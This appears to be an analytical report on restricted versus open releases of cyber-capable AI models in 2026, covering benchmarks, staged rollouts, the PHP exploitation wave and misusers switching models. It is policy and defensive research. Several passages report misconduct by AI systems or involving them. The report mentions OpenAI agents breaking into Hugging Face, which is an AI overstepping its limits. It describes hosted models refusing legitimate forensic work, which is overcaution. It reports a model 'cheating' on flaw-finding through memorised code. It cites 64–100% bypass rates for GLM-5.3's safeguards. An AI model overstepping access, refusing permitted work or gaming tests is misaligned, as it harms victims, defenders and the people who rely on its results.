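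OpenAI has opened a different feature to all its API customers, which generates a new voice from a description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. This requires no recording or consent, and the rules forbid asking for an imitation of a real person. The voices work with GPT-Live, a conversational model from July 2026. OpenAI still separates copying a particular person's voice from generating a convincing invented one, as it did in 2023, but it has made the second much more flexible.

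OpenAI can observe the creation of voices more reliably than their use. Customers can't create a voice under a no-retention agreement, but they can use one with GPT-Live under such an agreement. A voice created for a legitimate reason could later be used for fraud without OpenAI having a record of the speech.

OpenAI has not explained how the pilot led to any of this. Its December 2025 announcement mentions neither the partners' results nor competitors. The consent check and the vetting follow from what OpenAI already believed in March 2024, so the pilot may have confirmed the plan or had no influence on it. The long delay rules out the simple explanation that rivals forced a cautious developer to open up, since others had already been selling cloned voices for three years. By 2026, xAI also let customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

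This restraint probably prevents little fraud, because a scammer whom OpenAI turns away can use a free alternative. It may also do little harm to legitimate users, since most of them can go elsewhere too. The exceptions are people, whether scammers or legitimate users, who need better quality than the alternatives offer. OpenAI's product lead called the output "basically a human-caliber voice" in 2024. A scam call over a bad phone line doesn't require that quality, but a patient who wants to sound like herself again might. OpenAI itself clearly benefits, because its software is less likely to be used the next time someone fakes a president's voice.

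## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM models, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find flaws in software and, without human help, write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do much of the same work. This case is better measured than the earlier ones because government institutes tested closed and open models throughout.

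### What the restriction was for

That month, Axios reported Anthropic's warning that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected the model to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and saw the greatest danger in known but unpatched flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) explains that Anthropic's staff assumed other developers would catch up, and restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Anthropic also wanted time to build safeguards. In June, it wrote that a general release would need stronger safeguards than it or, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed. Filters strict enough to stop intruders tend to obstruct software maintainers too.

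Anthropic hardly aimed to learn how people misuse the model. It chose the first 50 or so partners so that they could repair software. The organizations it added in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic could expect to learn as little about crime from such a group as OpenAI did from Voice Engine's ten partners.

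### Ten thousand flaws and an unknown number of repairs

By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or roughly 180 a day. Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed, but it reported that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The 10,000 figure therefore measures discovery, which had become the easy part of the work.

Fixing 10,000 flaws between June 2 and the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, would have meant repairing about 800 a week, and users would then have had to install the fixes. Lee's Firefox study for Epoch AI showed that attackers can learn from a published fix before it reaches users.

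In response, Anthropic moved the program's support toward disclosure and repair, and many partners began using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic learned from the staged rollout that repairs lag behind discoveries, and a rival's release could not have made that lesson less useful, because it holds no matter who else has a similar model.

The protection the partners gained is harder to judge, because a repair only helps if an attacker would otherwise have found and used that flaw. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Attackers could therefore have found those bugs too, which makes the repairs more valuable even though it makes Mythos Preview less special.

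By August, Z.ai and its partners had verified 2,436 remaining flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Without comparing their list with Glasswing's, one can't tell whether Glasswing's partners missed these flaws, found but didn't fix them, or never examined that code.

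### The substitutes

| Date in 2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners | |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders | |
| June 16 | | GLM-5.2 weights |
| July 16 | | Kimi K3, hosted; weights due by July 27 |
| August 14 | | GLM-5.3 announced |
| About the end of August | | GLM-5.3 weights |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected approved customers | |

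The first substitute for Claude Mythos Preview was another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, within a month of Anthropic's announcement, tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was also the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's end-to-end attack simulations.

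The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). On a set of hard security puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be chance. Mythos Preview scored higher on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

CAISI had turned off both models' safeguards, so GPT-5.5's public users could not draw on all of this ability. They also had to go through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI might have seen misuse of GPT-5.5 that Anthropic could not. Neither company could see misuse of an open model run at home.

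GLM-5.2, the first of the two GLM models, was less capable than Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities to be level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and reported a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. But Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime. On this view, criminals gain more from a competent agent that they can run privately and use at every stage of a break-in than from a model that is brilliant at writing exploits but unavailable to them. GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as leading closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

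Saxe's argument is about what criminals could do and doesn't establish what they did. But a substitute for Mythos Preview may have arrived in June for ordinary intrusions that rely on known weaknesses, though none had arrived for building new exploits against hardened software.

Z.ai closed much of that gap in 59 days without a new base model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. In Z.ai's tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company had meant to teach the model to discover flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than intended.

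In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI arguably had one already, and Z.ai published one less than three months later. Two companies aren't "many," so the forecast isn't strictly wrong, but a defender who planned around six months would have been unprepared.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3, eleven days for Kimi K3

Z.ai also staged its release. It said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and it let only selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. KrASIA reported that the most sensitive security functions would at first go only to partners and verified users. Z.ai was also selling hosted access to the model before it released the weights.

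Two weeks is enough to look for faults. Partners can measure what the model does and report requests it should refuse, and the developer has time for another round of training. Z.ai could also watch its hosted customers, but it conceded that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. Z.ai could therefore use this stage to learn about a product with protections that many later users would not have.

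In tests by Anthropic and government institutes, the safeguards on these open models did little to prevent misuse. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguarded models withstood the tests that GLM-5.3 failed. Anthropic is judging its own work here, but the result suggests it had made some use of the time for its second aim.

Two weeks is a very short defender-first window. By Commey's formula, defenders who need a month on average to deploy a protection would manage it within two weeks only 37% of the time, even if no adversary had a substitute. They would do so 99% of the time in the nearly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's weights.

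Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, left a similar gap for Kimi K3, opening hosted access on July 16 and promising the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes tested the model together during this gap and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23. The assessment placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

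This evidence was useful and came while Moonshot could still change its mind, but it was thin. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so they relied mainly on ExploitBench and one simulated company network. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 tasks about 5% of the time. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, but it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulation had no active defenders and deliberately included a path to the target.

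Moonshot had set a release date for the weights before the institutes started their assessments, and Z.ai had also announced its approximate schedule in advance. Testing during a stage with a fixed end date can still uncover a fault serious enough to stop the release, but otherwise the release will probably go ahead on schedule regardless of the findings. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, when anyone could already download the model.

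### Level with which Mythos?

By the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5. According to Cyber Security News, the US government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, offline temporarily. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Confusing the two Anthropic models makes GLM-5.3 look further behind or further ahead than it was.

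| Model | ExploitBench, government tests | ExploitBench, Z.ai's figures | CyberGym, Z.ai's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.5% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21–24% | 24.4% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 32.2% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 54.4% | 84.5% |

CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by making the program fail. GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, but the top three models scored within a point of one another, so the test no longer separates them.

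It also measures only the first part of an attacker's work. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that one search for new flaws by CyberGym's researchers produced 759 crashes, from which manual checking confirmed just 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model had memorized contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this helps much less with flaws that were always there. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so the finding casts doubt on all developers' scores for finding flaws, including Z.ai's.

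ExploitBench, a harder test, gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and the patch that fixes it. The model must build the most powerful exploit it can and earns partial credit for 16 steps along the way, so a score of 54.4% doesn't mean that 54.4% of its attacks work. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% without completing any.

On this test, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by almost 24 points but came within 3 points of the score CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scores come from different testers, but the testers' results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 differ by at most 3 points, so the comparison is probably fair. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

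Fasano and colleagues likewise rate GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. They have an interest in this finding because their employer sells restricted models and it makes open ones look dangerous. But the finding also implies that Anthropic's lead had disappeared, and it is consistent with Z.ai's own numbers. They cite CAISI's September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

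GLM-5.3 did worse at attacks with several dependent stages. Irregular gave it 13 such scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leaders. So GLM-5.3 had about caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it was still behind Mythos 5 at that and behind the leading closed models at running a long operation.

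### How far open models lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in July, before GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that require ten years' experience. It then matched open-weight models to closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like two closed models released in February, a gap of 4 months. The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers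 this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

CAISI reached the same 4-month figure for GLM-5.2 with a different method. It combines results from several tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve 91% of them after that gain.

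Epoch AI estimates the lag in cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which, it notes, measure exploit development. For general capability, it finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, so open models seem to be somewhat further behind in security than overall. The estimates for cyber tasks differ partly because they rely on different tests, and there are so few leading open models that a single release can shift the result by months.

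GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days, or 4.2 months, after Mythos Preview, and its weights were released about 4.7 months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Both figures are at the low end of AISI's range and below Epoch AI's. This is faster than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for cyber capability. If open models had kept their usual distance behind that trend, they would have needed 11 months or more to match it. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the spring's jumps, and within weeks one of them did.

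This is partly because Z.ai trained specifically for this skill. A lag averaged over many security skills is a poor guide to how quickly a determined developer can catch up in one of them. On Irregular's multistage attacks, GLM-5.3's progress resembled a pattern that closed models had begun to show with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier. The lag is therefore between four and five months for one skill and perhaps eight for another, and the published ranges average over such differences.

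Comparing release dates also leaves out time at both ends. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, so its lead time was longer than 4.7 months. Attackers need time to put a model as large as GLM-5.3 to work, and how much depends on their money and skill. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each.

Attackers may also gain a capability sooner than the lag between closed and open models suggests. They may steal a closed model, get past the checks on a hosted one, or need nothing better than last year's open model. An attacker who can use a less capable model may care more about cost than capability. In AISI's tests, one run of a long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the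 price of one run with Opus.

### GPT-6 Cyber and restriction after parity

On November 5, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI restricted access to a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, much as Anthropic had done in April. The model went first to a select group of approved customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's program for advanced security work, and the rest of the program was due to follow within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical, up from High for its previous cyber model.

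Restricting access to a hacking model may seem pointless when anyone can download one. A commentary in Lawfare argues along these lines that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors. It recommends that governments focus instead on securing systems and prepare for a world in which everyone runs something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

This is right about any fixed level of capability, but the best closed models had improved further. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software at the core of many servers, and 588 of these flaws were previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in July with the same setup, and it was 22 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The Linux exploits only work for an attacker who already has access to the machine,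 so they can't be used to break in from the open internet. Even so, GPT-6 Cyber was clearly well ahead of any model an attacker could download.

Even after an open model matches an older model, restricting a better one can still prevent harm, but only the harm that requires the extra capability. As an invented example, suppose that an unrestricted GPT-6 Cyber would enable 100 serious intrusions a year, and that attackers could carry out 60 of them just as well with GLM-5.3. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber would then prevent 40 intrusions a year, or about 17 in total if an open model caught up after five months.

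Defenders can use the time that a staged rollout gives them to fix flaws. According to OpenAI's announcement, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla began shipping fixes soon after it got the reports. This is better evidence that flaws get fixed than Glasswing's total. It also shows why one head start is not enough, because stronger models keep finding serious flaws in code that experts and earlier models have already searched.

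Restricted access puts defenders outside the program at a disadvantage. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access suits companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies use must wait and accept whatever they are given. Anthropic had promised in June to give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software, and Z.ai offered to scan open projects for bugs with a GLM model. Maintainers can also use an open model without anyone's approval, but so can attackers. Blanco notes that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

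OpenAI also had commercial reasons for this arrangement. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth security model of the year, and Shao describes security as an important part of its plan to sell more to businesses. Google and Anthropic were courting the same customers with their own vetted programs. Vetting customers therefore no longer means giving up the whole market, as it seemed to in 2022, because the approved security teams are the customers. This makes restraint easier to sustain, but it also makes a developer's choice to restrict a model weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks the model is.

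The rollout can still teach OpenAI about its own system. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which is worth testing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Daily use by security professionals will show how often the model exceeds those limits, and GLM-5.3 doesn't affect that result.

The Daybreak and Glasswing logs will show little about criminals. Daybreak requires identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, The Next Web reported. GLM-5.3 probably drew hardly any misusers away from either program, because both had kept them out from the start. If someone used an AI model to break into a hospital in November, those logs would be among the least likely places to find evidence of it.

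## What followed the public release of GLM-5.3

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it feared what attackers would do with the model. From about the end of August, anyone could download a model roughly as good at building exploits. The months that followed are the closest thing to a test of what the restriction had prevented.

### What people predicted

In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe." Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers with the model would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" against nearly every program in use, and that chaos would result. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers.) On April 10, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile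 states would be "an actual disaster." Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as examples of language he mostly found exaggerated.

These forecasts are hard to check against events. Anthropic gave no date and said only what "could" happen. Mowshowitz and Wiblin described what would happen if attackers got Mythos itself, which, as far as anyone knows, they didn't. On April 28, Chmura made a more testable forecast that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, raising the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe predicted a black market in hosted access to open models. He also thought attackers would probably automate their work before the end of the year, much as programmers already had.

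### A quiet September and a bad October

By October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its safeguards were easy to bypass. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

October then brought so many disclosures of critical flaws, including some in PHP and GitLab, that people called it Black October. Lambert describes the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. But disclosures would have risen in 2026 even if attackers had never used an open model, because people usually report flaws to get them fixed, and defenders were searching much harder than before. Glasswing's partners had found thousands of serious flaws, and Z.ai's testers more than 1,000 of medium to high risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*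 (2026).

The most alarming flaws were two in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Withholding GLM-5.3 would therefore not have kept them secret. The PHP Foundation released emergency patches on October 21, but word had leaked early. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their own sites.

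Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. The security company OffSeq saw lighter traffic on its decoy servers. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counts nine source addresses in 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. These decoys record attempts but can't be broken into, so they don't show whether the attacks would have worked. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the first confirmed successes were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, and no mass exploitation had been reported as of October 26.

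Two days later, the Israeli security company Dream disclosed that a suspected China-linked attacker had taken full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that the attacker had used the PHP flaws together with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. This is the kind of attack Chmura had predicted, though one campaign doesn't establish a trend.

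It is also the closest publicly known case to a serious attack with an open model, though not a very close one. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's infrastructure, along with a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Both developers publish weights but also sell hosted access, and Claude Code can run other companies' models. Dream's evidence suggests that the attacker had help from AI, but it doesn't show which model did what or whether any of them ran on the attacker's own hardware. The published findings don't mention GLM-5.3.

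Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 first reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to enter a European government agency and had then let an AI agent explore it. An update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) says Unit 42 later retracted the claim about the PHP flaws because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. The same article describes a suspected North Korean operation that scanned 216 selected hosts so slowly that it was unlikely to trigger ordinary alarms.

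In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the language's small team of maintainers had known of the bug long before the October emergency. On November 23, Arghire (2026) described a related flaw that reopened the original attack path in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On December 3, Irei was still asking whether Black October had been an emergency or an overreaction. There was still no known case of investigators reliably tracing a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

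### Epoch AI's Firefox study

Epoch AI's study of Firefox measured what an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have done that autumn, whereas incident reports cover only attacks that were detected. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. The researchers tested whether an open model could recognize such a fix and turn it into a working attack before users received it. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, they gave GLM-5.3 simple tools and only the information public on the day of each release.

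The model's attack succeeded against all six Firefox releases tested: 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), these were all the versions current between September 17 and October 26. Anyone who used up-to-date Firefox in that period was therefore running a version the model could attack.

Each success cost about $1,000, excluding preparation. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, put the total spent on Firefox at more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. No hosting provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

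The study's main implication is that browser fixes may need to reach users sooner. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If Mozilla published fixes evenly through the week, an attacker who needed 48 hours for each would finish before the next release for 71% of them. An attacker who needed 12 hours would finish in time for 93%. These percentages are upper limits because many fixes are of no use to an attacker, but they show why Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public release. Users also need time to install the update.

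The researchers didn't look for evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps, and that a criminal would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

### Open models in defenders' hands

In the Firefox study, the attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27.

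Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best-documented case of defenders relying on an open model. After hosted models refused to process the attack records, its staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days, according to 华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to set up a vetted model on their own machines before they need one.

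This is good advice even if such refusals turn out to be rare, because an investigator can't wait for a provider to approve an exemption during an attack. But the case is weaker as evidence about open releases in general. Hugging Face's business is built on open models. It also didn't identify the hosted models that refused, so outsiders can't check whether one of the programs for vetted defenders would have solved the problem. And the break-in came before GLM-5.3, so withholding that model wouldn't have affected the investigation.

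Defenders had also been gaining experience for longer than attackers. Saxe thought in June that defenders were much faster at fixing the bugs advanced models found than attackers were at exploiting new ones. He gave no figures, and the PHP attacks show that a fix doesn't protect people who haven't installed it.

### Lambert's argument

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He accepted that a Mythos leak would have caused more security incidents and been bad for society, but he expected it would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a step change in risk.

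On October 30, after the PHP disclosures, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it," and that he was no security expert. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also credited some AI safety researchers with describing the coming instability reasonably. He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder on security and public infrastructure going down, and October fell into the first, milder category.

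He treats GLM-5.3 in September as a stand-in for Mythos in April. The most important difference is the repairs made in between. An open Mythos could have been used against software that Glasswing's partners had not yet searched. A crude adjustment is to assume that harm is proportional to the number of usable flaws that remain open. If defenders closed a share *r* of them between April and the end of August, the same model would have done 1/(1−*r*) times as much harm in April. That is 1.25 times as much if *r* is 20% and ten times as much if *r* is 90%.

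Nobody has published an estimate of *r*, but a value near 90% is hard to believe. The PHP flaws remained in some of the world's most widely used software throughout the defender-first window, and GLM-5.3 breached every Firefox release in the study. The repairs probably made the autumn calmer, but they are unlikely to be the only reason no disaster occurred. The adjustment would understate the repairs' value if partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first, since one flaw in a common firewall can matter more than a thousand others. It also leaves out how much less prepared security teams would have been in April.

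Attackers need time to put a new model to use. An extension of Commey's model allows for this by separating the release date from the date when each group can use the release effectively. If the time from a model's release to a publicly known attack follows an exponential distribution with an average of six months, only about 17% of the eventual attacks would have become public in the first five weeks, roughly the period Lambert could observe when he first made the argument. By December 5, the share would be about 42%. But the attacker whom Dream investigated broke into servers within four days of the PHP patches, so skilled groups can move fast when they have a flaw to work with. Delay explains the quiet September better than it explains the lack of a catastrophe by December.

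Some attacks will also have gone unreported or unattributed. Saxe cites detailed public accounts of hackers using AI, including reports by Anthropic, which could observe misuse of its own hosted models. Nobody has equivalent logs for a copy of GLM-5.3 that criminals run on their own hardware. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of ten, there would be a 35% chance that they attributed none of ten serious GLM-5.3 attacks to it. The absence of attributed incidents is therefore weak evidence that attackers weren't using it. This problem matters less for Lambert's main claim, because people would notice a collapse of hospital or power systems whichever model was responsible, whereas espionage could go unnoticed.

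Finally, **GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos and the other leading closed models at attacks with several dependent stages**. Pogorelec reported that it refused none of the scenarios in Irregular's tests but failed most of them, so it was held back by a lack of skill rather than by safeguards. The three calm months after its release are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with an open model that can reliably run a long operation on its own.

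For GLM-5.3 and the software of late 2026, "acceleration" has so far been a better description than "disaster." The claim about April is less certain. It could be right because attackers who wanted a capable agent had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, and GLM-5.3 added little to what they were ready to use. That explanation has little to do with either repairs or exaggeration.

### How to tell an overstated danger from a useful head start

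The fairly calm autumn doesn't show whether the danger was overstated or the head start worked, because both explanations predict it. If the danger was overstated, attackers would have done little with an open Mythos even in April, whereas if the head start worked, they would have done much more then than they could in September. Four other observations could help distinguish the two explanations.

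| Observation | If the danger was overstated | If the head start worked |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's success against April and late-August versions of the same software | Similar, or high against both with little real-world harm | Much higher against the April versions |
| Successful attacks on software that Glasswing's partners repaired, compared with similar software they didn't | Little difference | Fewer on the repaired software |
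| Flaws that attackers try on decoy servers | Few of those that defenders fixed from April to August | Many of those flaws |
| Harm to organizations that install updates late | About as far above average as before | Further above average from September on |

Researchers could make the first comparison now. Epoch AI's method already restricts the model to information that was public on a given day, and once the environment exists, testing each further version might cost about $1,000, as it did for the Firefox releases. The main difficulty is that GLM-5.3 can draw on memorized code, as it did in Irregular's tests. If its training data included this summer's fixes, it would do better against April's software than an attacker's model could have done in April. Researchers could reduce this problem by focusing on flaws that developers fixed in late August, which are less likely to be in the training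 data.

To compare repaired and unrepaired software, outsiders would need to know what Glasswing's partners fixed and when. The number of repairs that had reached users by the end of August would be a much better measure of whether the head start worked than Anthropic's count of discoveries.

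## Whether misusers move to the less restricted model

A developer's logs lose value only to the extent that misusers leave its model. The earlier illustration called the share who leave *d* and showed how much depends on it, but the public evidence on its size is mostly anecdotal. The most detailed anecdotes come from AI companies' threat reports, which describe misuse the companies have detected and stopped. A few of the people in these reports switched models, but more added a second model and kept using the first. Some went to great trouble to stay on a monitored model when they could have downloaded an open one.

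OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 30 operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, along with attempts by other developers to copy its models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the share in which misusers switched models is weak evidence of how common switching is. The period the report covers also ended just as GLM-5.3's weights came out, too early to show how misusers responded.

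### After a ban or a refusal

In 2024, OpenAI shut down a covert influence operation that it called A2Z. Anthropic later exposed an operation on Claude, which OpenAI linked to the same actor and called a striking example of how such actors "can hop between models." Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) interpreted the same facts as suggesting that the actor was using both. The companies' reports give the order in which they caught the actor, which may not be the order in which it started using their models. Either way, both companies keep logs.

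A second case shows more clearly that a misuser can carry on after a refusal. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the user's reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, though OpenAI didn't establish which model, if any, was used to plan this campaign.

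The refusal didn't stop the campaign, though the campaign attracted almost no attention. The most-viewed version of one video had four views. The user moved the refused work to other models but kept using OpenAI's for help with the paperwork, which is how OpenAI learned about operations run partly on other models.

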